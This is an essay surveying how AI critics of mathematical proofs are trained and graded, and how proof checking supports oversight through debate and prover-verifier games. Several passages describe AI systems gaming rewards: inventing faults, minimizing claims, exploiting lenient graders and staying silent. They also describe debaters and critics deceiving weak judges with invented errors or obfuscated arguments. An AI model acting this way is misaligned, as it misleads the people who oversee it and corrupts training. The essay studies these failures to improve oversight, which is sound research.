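The other mechanical judge was KataGo, a program that estimates each player's chance of winning a game of Go. The explanations were written commentary on positions, and the classifier predicted which of ten bands the winning chance fell into. Its accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 25.1% without the added objective. When the researchers swapped in commentary from another position, the prediction matched the commentary in 52–55% of cases, the original position in 14.5%, and neither in the remaining third or so. The model processes the board before the commentary, so the hidden states over the commentary can contain information about the board. The 81.1% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the words alone reveal who is winning.

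Unlike the first two tests, a third test, on computer code, graded explanations that the model wrote itself. For a sorting program, the model's structured tag gave the correct running time, but its prose described a program that adds up a list. The prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the code examples reviewed, although the classifier's score was 98.6%. Multiplying the weight of the classifier's objective by 10,000 did not help, because that objective acts on hidden states, not on word choice.

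This test shows that a model can encode the right verdict while writing an unrelated explanation. It doesn't show how often ordinary models write such explanations, because the training data deliberately paired programs with mismatched ones. The Lean test suggests why a verdict in the text is weak evidence of how the model reasoned. One of its stock sentences is that a proof of p alone doesn't prove "p and q". Anyone can infer from this that the proof fails, but a model could have rejected the proof on other grounds and added the sentence afterwards.

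In LeanPRM's training, by contrast, the reward affects what the model writes, but it favors text that leads to the right labels, whether or not the text is true.

When a model critiques a proof, whether its stated reason is right often matters more than how it found the error. Critique A is valid even if the model first noticed the error another way, because a reader can check that x = 0 satisfies x² = 3x. The model's actual reasoning matters more when a reader can't check the critique.

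### A second model that checks the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) present the main alternative to Lean's labels in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The critic reads a proof, lists any faults and predicts the grade.

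At first the reward depended only on the format and on how close the predicted grade s′ was to the experts' grade s. A critic could therefore earn full reward by guessing the grade and inventing faults. To prevent this, experts graded a set of critiques, and the team trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to grade critiques in the same way. The critic's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

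where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's grade for the critique.

Suppose experts give the flawed proof about x² = 3x a grade of 0.5, and all three critics predict 0.5. If the second model grades well, critique A earns 1 and critique B earns 0, because the only fault B reports is not real. Critique C's score is harder to predict, because step 2 does need more justification and the second model might accept the complaint.

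The second model checks only the faults that a critique reports. Under its instructions, a critique that finds no faults counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A missed error lowers the reward only through the grade prediction. A critic that gave this proof full marks would earn 0.5, more than critique B earns. If a critic is sure that the grade is 0.5 but not sure why, naming a single fault raises its expected reward only when that fault is more than 50% likely to be real. This discourages inventing faults but also rewards leaving out minor errors, although reporting no faults earns nothing on a proof graded 0.

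Adding the second model raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the predicted grades stayed the same. A test of verdicts alone would have missed this improvement. But the second model both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that this model scores highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. The model also assesses its own proofs, and this assessment counts for 24% of its reward, so admitting that a proof is wrong earns more reward than falsely claiming that it is right. With a lot of computation, including 64 critiques of each candidate proof, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians graded these proofs,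 so the results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the checking of critiques contributed.

In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the human graders entirely. The critic wrote several critiques of each new proof, and the second model voted on whether the faults they reported were real. If it confirmed none, the proof received full marks. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, if every critique missed a proof's errors, the proof would be labeled correct and the next critic would learn from that label. Lean's labels don't depend on the critic's abilities in this way.

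*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later model, Speciale, that used the same techniques and reached the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International and China Mathematical Olympiads. Kong and colleagues changed the method by giving the grading model experts' notes on each proof, so that it can also penalize a critic for missing an error. On 94 held-out proofs, the critic rewarded for its explanations rejected 72.1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded only for its verdicts, and accepted slightly more of the sound ones. The difference amounts to only a few proofs, but if it holds up in larger tests, scoring the explanation also improves the verdict.

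### Requiring evidence that Lean can check

A critic could instead have to back its objection with something a proof assistant can test. For step 2 of the example, critique A supplies the value x = 0, and Lean can confirm that

$$0^2 = 3 \cdot 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \neq 3$$

Critique B would need a negative x that satisfies x² = 3x, and none exists. Critique C makes no testable claim. This method therefore separates the good critique from both bad ones without needing a model to judge the reasoning.

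The critic could also name a missing hypothesis, here x ≠ 0. A prover would add it and try to prove the step again. This test needs a safeguard, because a critic could name the conclusion itself, x = 3, as the missing hypothesis, which would make the step trivial.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, connect counterexamples with missing hypotheses. They start with a theorem that has hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a conclusion C, drop H₁, and train models to find a counterexample to what remains:

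$$\exists x \;\; H_2(x) \wedge \neg C(x)$$

Any counterexample x must violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would make C true. In the example, H₁ is x ≠ 0, so the counterexample must be 0, which identifies what is missing from the proof. During training, a Lean proof of the counterexample earns a reward of 0.8, and a proof that some x violates H₁ earns 0.2, which gives the model some feedback on hard problems.

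The method produced about 575,000 practice problems, but the small models that Li and colleagues trained still had difficulty finding counterexamples. On 3,000 reasoning steps from attempted proofs, their system refuted 213 with one try per step, compared with 144 for the best existing prover. With nine tries per step, their system refuted 295. The benchmark contains some inaccuracies, so these counts are not success rates on false steps.

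Their reward also has a loophole. The formal statement is only that some counterexample exists, so a prover can use a different value from the critic's. A critic that proposed x = 5 could then get credit for a proof that uses x = 0. Putting the critic's own value into the statement, as in the check of x = 0, closes this loophole.

A critic could also offer a formal negation of the step. But certified refutations, including counterexamples and negations, can expose only false claims, not gaps in the argument.

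Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use a broader standard to compare models on mathematics that people can't fully grade. Every critique must include evidence that someone can check from a short excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample, a specific missing argument or an undefined symbol. Model judges vote on the critic's claim, and people decide when the judges disagree. Under these rules, critique C would probably fail because it doesn't say what is missing. A valid complaint about a gap can succeed, but that depends on judgment rather than on Lean. An answer that survives may still be wrong, because its critics may have missed an error.

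### Testing whether a critique helps repair the proof

A good critique should also help a prover fix the proof. After reading critique A, a prover can treat x = 0 separately and note that 0 is at most 3. Lean could check a formal version of the repaired proof, so this test can reward critiques that point out gaps as well as those that point out false claims.

Rewarding successful repairs alone can distort a critic's judgment. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to assess solutions to problems with a known final answer. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critics too often let wrong answers stand. When the reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, they suggested changes too often and spoiled correct answers. Training on verdicts first, then on verdicts and repairs together, worked better. *RefCritic*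 (2025) also rewards both verdicts and repairs.

A capable prover can succeed without a good critique. It might repair the proof about x² = 3x after reading B or C, because both point to step 2, or discard the proof and write a new one. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers could give the prover the error's location with and without the explanation:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{repair} \mid \text{location and explanation}) - P(\text{repair} \mid \text{location})$$

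On an easy theorem, even critique A might score close to 0 by this measure, because the prover can succeed without it. A critic could also raise its score by writing out the whole repaired proof, which would train it as a prover. And if the theorem is false, even a perfect critique can't lead to a valid proof.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward that addresses part of this problem. A judge model reads the original text, the critique and the revision, then scores whether the critique named a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. This makes it harder for a useless critique to get credit for an unrelated improvement, but the reward again depends on a model's opinion.

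### Having people or models grade the explanation

Graders can assess any critique, including complaints that no formal test covers. Researchers were interested in training critics to explain errors before LeanPRM. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained critics to find bugs in model-written code, and another OpenAI study used games between a solver and a checker to make solutions easier to follow.

A grader has to score more than whether an explanation supports the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judges that correctly preferred an answer of about 6.62 hours to one of about five minutes. One judge identified the faulty unit conversion. The other called the five-minute figure correct and based its preference largely on presentation. Both explanations scored almost perfectly on whether they supported the verdict, but separate scores for soundness and coverage revealed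 the difference.

Expert graders are expensive, and models in training can exploit automated ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that graders accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, omitted the required reasoning or merely mentioned the right topic. A weak grader allowed about seven times as much exploitation as a strong one, though both made similar kinds of mistakes. Critique C could benefit from such leniency. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a better grader can't fix a badly written standard. If a critique's score is an average over its claims, the critic can raise it by making fewer claims. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) calls this risk claim minimization.

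Kong and colleagues made the grader's job much easier by giving it an answer key, but the key required about 2,000 expert annotations for training. Lean could supply a rough substitute. If the formal version of step 2 used the library's theorem for canceling a common factor, Lean would report that x ≠ 0 remained unproved. The grader could use that message to tell that critique A names the missing condition and critique B does not. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues already collect Lean's error messages to label their proofs but don't use them to score the critic's reasoning. The grader would still have to recognize messages that come only from faults in the Lean code, or it would penalize critics for missing errors that the English proof doesn't contain.

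## What happens to valid criticisms that cannot be formalized?

If the reward depends on Lean, a critic can receive it only for criticisms that can be written in Lean. A referee may be right that a definition is ambiguous, or that the main idea is 40 years old, and still have no claim that Lean can check. If training counts every unconfirmed criticism as a mistake, the critic will learn to stop raising these objections, even when they are valid.

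### Six kinds of criticism

Some criticisms cannot yet be checked formally, but only because nobody has written the necessary Lean code. Wang and colleagues note that mathlib's definitions and lemmas largely set the practical limits of what Lean can check. Even when a paper has a formal proof, that proof may not cover important parts of the paper. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) lists what its Lean code leaves out, including the explicit constants in one of its main theorems. If a critic found a mistake in one of those constants, the existing code could not confirm it, but a longer formalization could.

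Writing the missing Lean can also turn a vague doubt into a precise one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is a first-person account of rebuilding a sixty-page argument in Lean on a reviewer's advice. Lean accepted large parts of it but not one claim, which the author then realized the manuscript had never proved. The author was left with a theorem that holds if that claim does.

A larger library does not remove the difficulty with ambiguity, because the ambiguity is in the English. A classic problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. Lean can verify all three calculations but not the criticism that the question fails to specify a method. Marro and colleagues accept two incompatible readings as evidence that a question is badly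 posed, and they drop the question if the objection succeeds.

A critic may also object that the theorem proved is not the one advertised. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a search for new methods in OpenAI's 722 papers, describes a group that refutes a conjecture of Kaplansky's. By an earlier theorem, the group would also be non-sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. The Lean statement does not include this consequence. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) found a similar problem in a project to formalize faster integer multiplication methods. The project's website marked five of ten goals "Proved", but two of the five proofs covered only special cases with fixed constants.

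Some objections about earlier literature can be formalized. If a paper cites a false theorem, trying to formalize the cited proof in Lean can expose the error, but code that assumes the theorem will not. Lean cannot check claims of novelty, because a formal proof does not show who used a method first. For example, one of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 concerns the permanent, a relative of the determinant. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that reviewers thought the proof very likely correct but questioned how it described its originality. Its general tools were already well established, and the new part was their application to the permanent.

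Other objections concern a mathematical model's assumptions about the world. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the equations, which Scientific American calls "impossible in nature". The objection that the equations stop describing real water at that point is correct, though the theorem still holds. Lean can work out what follows from a different assumption about fluids, but deciding which assumption fits water takes physics and measurement.

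Finally, some criticisms are judgments of clarity or importance. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample. Mathematicians can give good reasons for this view, but they cannot derive it from axioms.

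Missing definitions and unformalized citations are temporary problems that will lessen with more work on Lean's library. The other objections depend on facts outside the formal text, such as what an English sentence means, what an announcement promised or how water behaves. Because a formal proof derives statements from axioms, it can check parts of these objections, such as the three chord calculations, but cannot check any of them in full.

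### What reviewers checked in OpenAI's ten proofs

The ten results from August 2026 show how much work can remain after Lean has accepted a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people wrote up the model's arguments with its help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 chapter assessments, at least one for each result. In the main results, they found no confirmed error that had survived further checking. Most of the remaining concerns were about the written papers.

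The strongest reservation is about Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer calls for major revision because several steps in the analysis are too compressed for a reader to verify independently. Another asks only for minor revision. Neither found an error, and Lean's acceptance is good evidence that the theorem is true, but the explanations are still missing. If a training pipeline labeled this chapter "correct" because Lean accepted the theorem, a critic that made the first reviewer's complaint would lose reward for it.

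Sienicki and Sienicki use four categories that a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't express:

- A confirmed error is a false statement, an invalid inference or a similar established fault.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification.
- An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader can restore without changing the claim. One lemma in Chapter 10, for example, calls an optimization "direct" without showing the steps.
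- Incomplete verification means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge.

Chapter 6, on quantum parallel repetition, shows that a criticism can be mathematically sound and still be wrong about the paper. An early audit objected to a condition in one lemma. The paper's condition uses the probability of failure, $\mathbb{P}(\overline{W_i} \mid W_D)$, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar over $W_i$, which turned it into the probability of success. The altered formula may have a counterexample, in which case Lean could have confirmed the objection, and a critic would have been rewarded for criticizing a formula the paper doesn't contain. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

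Later research added evidence that neither Lean nor a referee had provided. Other mathematicians used the method of Chapter 3 to build new examples, and one preprint gives a stronger version of the hardness result in Chapter 7. If the preprint's definitions match OpenAI's, its theorem implies the Chapter 7 result.

This audit is weaker than 18 independent verifications would be. The reports differ in depth, three chapters have only one report, and some reviewers accepted parts of an argument without rederiving them. Sienicki and Sienicki also contributed to the reviews they summarize, so their summary is not an independent judgment.

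### Can a machine check what a formal statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, use the same ten results to argue that cheap formal proof leaves people with a different job, not a smaller one. They divide verification into three layers:

- Derivational validity is whether the formal proof follows the rules, which the kernel checks.
- Representational fidelity is whether the formal statement means what the informal question means.
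- Epistemic significance is whether the result is new and important.

To judge the second layer of OpenAI's Lean code, a person has to read the statements, which take up 55.6 kilobytes, but not the proofs, which take up about 20.6 megabytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement files also define 218 terms of their own, and the reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the operator algebras built from them, is only 223 lines long, but checking it takes someone who knows both Lean and that branch of mathematics.

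Kallel and El Louadi argue that software can never take over the second layer, because a formal check can only compare formal texts. Checking a Lean statement against an English question would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check whether that version was faithful. Any further formal version would need the same check, so they conclude that the process must end in a human judgment.

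The argument shows that no formal proof can establish that a Lean statement matches an English one, but it doesn't show that a human must make the final judgment. A language model can compare the two texts directly, as a person does, without first formalizing the English, though either may be wrong. For example, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on the FaithAlign benchmark were usually right when the model had the full context. People supplied the answers used to score it, but they don't have to judge every later statement. Kallel and El Louadi reply, in effect, that success on old pairs of statements can't certify a new one. That is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar mathematics, where they may do much worse, but whether models can make these judgments is still a question for experiments.

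People can also judge a definition once and let software reuse their judgment. Mickus and Petkevičius describe this approach for the roughly 17.4-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Checkers used software to confirm that its statement and definitions matched the version already in mathlib. Likewise, wherever mathlib already has one of OpenAI's 218 terms, a Lean proof that the two definitions are equivalent could replace a human comparison. People would still need to judge the definitions of new concepts.

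The main example in Kallel and El Louadi's *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* is weaker than it looks. The example is OpenAI's fourth result, a counterexample to Connes's conjecture. A critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample fail the requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. The dispute was still open four weeks later, and Kallel and El Louadi present it as a failure to settle what the formalization means. But they also report that the Lean statement includes this requirement and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted the proof, so the groups in the formal proof meet the requirement unless the checker is at fault. Readers still have to check the other definitions and whether the paper presenting the counterexample describes the same groups.

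*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives another counterexample to the conjecture, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol but independently of OpenAI's project. This counterexample is a single pair of groups, so it does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

### How a reward can teach silence

Suppose a critic notices a possible fault, and its criticism has a 0.9 probability of being valid. If the criticism is valid, Lean can confirm it with probability 0.4, and Lean never confirms an invalid one. The chance of confirmation is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If a confirmed criticism earns +1 and any other criticism earns −1, the expected reward is

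$$0.36 \times 1 + 0.64 \times (-1) = -0.28$$

Saying nothing earns 0, so the critic learns to stay silent about a fault that is real nine times out of ten. About 84% of the criticisms that receive the penalty are valid. Becoming more accurate would not help, because even a criticism that was certain to be valid would earn −0.2 on average. Under this rule, speaking pays only when

$$P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{valid}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

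Any kind of criticism that Lean confirms less than half the time will therefore disappear, however good the critic becomes at it.

Leaving unconfirmed criticisms unscored changes the result. The table compares this criticism with one that is valid only 10% of the time. The last row shows the result if Lean can also refute 40% of invalid criticisms, for example by proving the step the critic called false.

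| Reward rule | Good criticism (90% valid) | Poor criticism (10% valid) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if confirmed, −1 otherwise | −0.28 | −0.92 |
| +1 if confirmed, 0 otherwise | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| +1 if confirmed, −1 if refuted, 0 otherwise | +0.32 | −0.32 |

Dropping the penalty makes even the poor criticism worth raising, so the critic would learn to object to everything. Penalizing only refuted criticisms encourages the good criticism and discourages the poor one. This works less well if Lean refutes invalid criticisms much less often than it confirms valid ones. If it refuted only 10% of invalid criticisms, a critic would gain reward on average from any objection with more than a 20% chance of being valid.

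A reward of 0 can discourage valid criticisms, because training methods like LeanPRM's compare each response's reward with the average for the same proof. Suppose three of eight responses earn +1 for a confirmed criticism and the other five earn 0 for valid criticisms that Lean can't check. The average is 0.375, so training makes those five less likely. To leave them unscored, the trainer has to remove them before computing the average.

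Even then, the critic gets feedback only on the kinds of criticism that Lean can check. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, reports that when a checker wrongly rejected every answer of a certain type, question-answering models learned to avoid that type. One began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. A critic might similarly learn to report algebra slips and ignore unclear definitions, but this is a prediction, since the survey's examples do not involve critics of proofs.

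LeanPRM's reward has a version of this problem. If a proof is labeled correct, the critic gets no reward for flagging a step as unclear, even when the complaint is fair.

### Comparing the remedies

Researchers could deal with these missing labels in four ways:

| Remedy | Effect on coverage | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cases out | Lowest, since the critic never trains on them | Labels stay as good as the formal checks |
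| Label them "undetermined" | Keeps the cases but gives no verdict on them | Avoids false labels if the critic isn't rewarded for the label itself |
| Add human or model grades | Can include every kind of criticism | Depends on the graders |
| Train separate critics | Can include every kind that has its own data | Keeps grading errors out of the Lean-trained critic |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave such cases out, including badly posed theorems. This keeps misleading labels out of the data, but the critic cannot learn to object to badly posed theorems because it never trains on any. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline, so it would not reveal this weakness.

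An "undetermined" label, like the "inconclusive" result in FaithSieve, at least records that the question is open, so someone can check the case again when Lean's library has grown. But a critic trained to predict this label will learn which topics are hard to formalize, not which criticisms are valid. If the critic loses a point for refuted criticisms but not for undetermined ones, it can also protect a weak objection by making it too vague to test.

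Grades from people or models can fill the gap if the trainer uses them only where Lean gives no answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites one model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Judging criticisms is a different task, but suppose a grader made errors at those rates on the cases that Lean left undecided, and the critic received +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The good criticism in the table would then average 0.67 and the poor one −0.46. Even such a grader would increase the difference between their average rewards, provided the critic did not learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

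Some experiments on answers to math problems support this combination. *Checking the Checkers* describes one in which a small model reviewed only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. However, the study did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers.

Adding more model judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. The survey cites a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

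Human graders can concentrate on disputed cases. In the main experiment by Marro and colleagues, models made about 620 claims that an answer was wrong. Model judges were unanimous on all but 44 of these, so only about 7% went to people. The human work still took about 90 hours, and some unanimous verdicts may have been wrong. The experiment is also little help in deciding how to grade complaints about ambiguity, since people ruled on only one claim that a question was badly posed.

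One critic could learn from Lean which steps fail, and a separate critic could learn from referees which passages are unclear. Their reports could disagree without either being wrong. For Chapter 8, the first might accept the theorem while the second asked for major revision. A critic of novelty would also need to search earlier papers. The difficulty is finding enough expert examples. A collection the size of the 18 assessments of OpenAI's results would be far too small to train on.

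None of these projects compares the four remedies on the same critic. A useful test would start with referee reports in which experts had marked each criticism as valid or invalid and sorted it by kind. Researchers could train one critic per remedy, then count the valid and invalid criticisms each critic raised in each category. A single accuracy score would not be enough, because a critic could get better at finding algebra errors but stop mentioning ambiguity.

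## Can these critics help oversee work beyond formal proof?

AI systems can now formalize research mathematics on a large scale. If a model can turn a paper into Lean, the kernel can check the proof, so a critic that reads prose is mostly unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true and already trusts the formal statement.

It is a weaker argument against prose critics in general. Formal checking like FaithSieve's takes far more resources than a direct reading, which may be justified for an important theorem but not for every argument a model writes in a day. The ShadowBench results show that faithful translation is still rare at research level. Checking a theorem in Lean also doesn't establish whether the written proof is right, and people learn from the written proof and build on it.

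In any case, people mostly need help with work that has no formal version, such as a proposed experiment or a medical recommendation.

### Three uses and their assumptions

Formal verdicts could support the oversight of such work in three ways:

| Use | What formal verdicts provide | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Train critics for work that nobody can check formally | Labeled errors to learn from | Skill at finding errors in proofs carries over to other work |
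| Measure whether an oversight method rewards truth | Test cases with known errors | A method that favors truth on these cases also favors it where nobody knows the answer |
| Check the formal parts of a mixed argument | Verdicts on those parts | The formal claims mean what the argument needs, and someone can judge the rest |

The most modest use is checking the formal parts of an argument, which researchers could do now. Suppose a report recommends a new way of storing data. It includes a proof that the method never exceeds a certain amount of memory, and measurements to support the claim that it will be fast in practice. Lean can check the proof of the memory limit, but not whether the measurements represent future use.

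How much it helps to check part of an argument in Lean depends on where the argument is weak. Suppose an argument has 20 claims that must all be true, Lean can check 15 of them, and errors are independent. If each claim is 98% likely to be true, the whole argument has a $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, chance of holding. If Lean confirms the 15 formal claims, this rises to $0.98^5$, or about 90%. But if the five informal claims are each only 80% likely to be true and the other 15 stay at 98%, the same checks raise the chance from about 24% to only 33%. Readers who see that Lean has confirmed 15 of the 20 claims may be much more than 33% confident in the argument.

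### Which kinds of transfer have researchers tested?

Training a critic on proofs and then using it on other work can involve several changes at once:

| Change | Tested on a formally trained critic? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems to hard ones | Yes, up to problems that experts can grade | Gains by the FoVer and LeanPRM critics on harder mathematics |
| Honest mistakes to deliberate deception | No | Planted errors, and models instructed to mislead |
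| Proofs to empirical claims | Barely | FoVer's results on knowledge questions, and debates about science |
| Proofs to moral claims | No | None |

The LeanPRM critic's performance improved on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded, which is encouraging evidence that such critics can help with difficult work. Lean could also label proofs that are too hard for experts to grade, so critics could be tested on those too.

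Catching deliberate deception is a different problem from catching accidental errors. A deceptive model would put its errors where readers are least likely to look, whereas LeanPRM's flawed proofs all come from attempts to prove the theorem. Training on LeanPRM did make the critic better at detecting the planted errors in PRMBench, but inserting an error is easier than learning to get one past a critic.

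In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models are prompted to deceive. They trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In one version, a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver did so at first, but training soon overrode the prompt and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, probably because right answers were easier to defend. In another version, prompts told both solver and critic to mislead an even weaker judge. The solver again learned to answer correctly, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. Kenton and colleagues call prompting a relatively mild test and leave learned deception to future work.

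FoVer's training did not significantly improve results on knowledge questions. This is not surprising, because a critic reading about a drug trial may need to know how the researchers chose their patients, and it does not learn that from practice with valid inferences.

People disagree about how moral claims should be labeled. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) avoids this problem in its outline of a safety argument based on debate. The outline covers questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments.

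### What known errors could reveal about an oversight method

Formal labels could be useful even if critics trained on them never work outside mathematics, because studies of oversight need test cases with known errors. Most such studies ask only whether a judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that researchers can't be confident a method will generalize unless they know whether judges found the real fault. They explain how this information would help with three kinds of method:

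- **Critique.** Researchers could compare the faults that a critic reports with those that experts found.
- **Debate.** Two strong models argue before a weaker judge. If the judge's accuracy falls on harder questions, the judge may simply be confused, or misleading arguments may have started to win. Misleading arguments are more worrying, because training would then reward dishonesty. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether the debaters point to real flaws.
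- **Prover-verifier games.** A strong, untrusted model writes a solution, and a weaker, trusted model checks it. (The "verifier" here is a model, not a proof assistant.) If people find the solutions harder to follow as problems get harder, known errors could show whether the strong model has begun to use misleading arguments.

The *FindTheFlaws* data covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. One programming test uses only arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors, so a model can't pass by agreeing with the verdict. Experts checked or wrote the annotations, which is expensive. Lean can label far more steps, but only in mathematics.

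One way to summarize an oversight method is by how much more it pays to be honest:

$$A = \text{average reward for honest arguments} - \text{average reward for dishonest ones}$$

If the honest side wins 70% of debates and each win earns 1 point, then A = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A method should keep A above zero even after the models have trained to win. When Lean has labeled the proofs, researchers can tell which side is right without relying on the judge. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that experiments designed around debate do not generalize to other methods, and propose a common benchmark.

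Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives a reason to label steps instead of final answers. In its pilot debates, models often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A critic that exposed such a step could lead the judge to reject an answer scored as correct. If the steps were labeled, the critic would get credit for finding the error.

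### Arguments with no step that is easy to fault

Critics work best when an argument has a flaw that someone can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument in which neither side knew which step was false, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest side can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest critic could also say about a long argument that is sound.

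Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is composite without finding a factor. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false. But a critic that could always tell which one was false could also factor the number by trying different values of X, and factoring is much harder than the quick test.

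Barnes and Christiano also describe a method for ordinary subjects. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that sound reasonable but have only about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. The chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is then about 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the critic doesn't know where.

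Lean handles obfuscated arguments well if they are completely formal. The author has to prove every claim, so Lean rejects an unproved claim such as "no prime factor below X", and nobody has to find the flaw. But experts are often justified in believing things they can't prove step by step, and requiring formal proof would rule those out too. A critic trained on LeanPRM might have the same problem. It learns to flag unjustified steps, so it could object to an honest argument based on experience as much as to an obfuscated one.

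Formal labels may be more useful for building tests. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that most oversight experiments have been too weak to detect obfuscation, and asks for data sets that probe it. Researchers could make some by multiplying two primes and keeping the factors secret. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. A false argument that 8,633 is prime might claim that it has no prime factor up to 50 and none from 51 to 92. Together these claims would prove that it is prime, because 93² is more than 8,633. Lean can use the factor 89 to certify that the second claim is false. With much larger primes, the researchers would know which step is false, but the debaters could not find it. However, Barnes and Christiano warn that number puzzles look different from honest arguments, so a judge might learn to distrust the puzzles on sight.

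Brown-Cohen and Irving propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. A prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is can't predict the estimator's mistakes better than chance, so it earns almost no reward. An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

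Mathematical proofs don't fit this condition well, because one false step can invalidate them. Barnes commented that the definition appears to exclude any argument whose steps must all be correct. Arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence fit better, so this kind of debate may suit empirical questions more than the proofs that Lean can label.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate this way about reading-comprehension questions, but the models barely learned. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The tests included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so nobody yet knows whether the protection works in practice.

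### Recent tests of debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky and colleagues, uses programming problems and logic puzzles to compare debate with consultancy, in which a model defends its answer and no critic replies. For three of five pairs of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's F1 score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. For the other two, the changes were −0.2 and +1.4, neither significant.

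Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The critic pointed out that the total is always at least 2n − 1, so n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible. The judge checked this and rejected the program. In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, but the judge imagined a special case that wasn't in the code. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate. With only five pairs, these conditions are only a plausible explanation.

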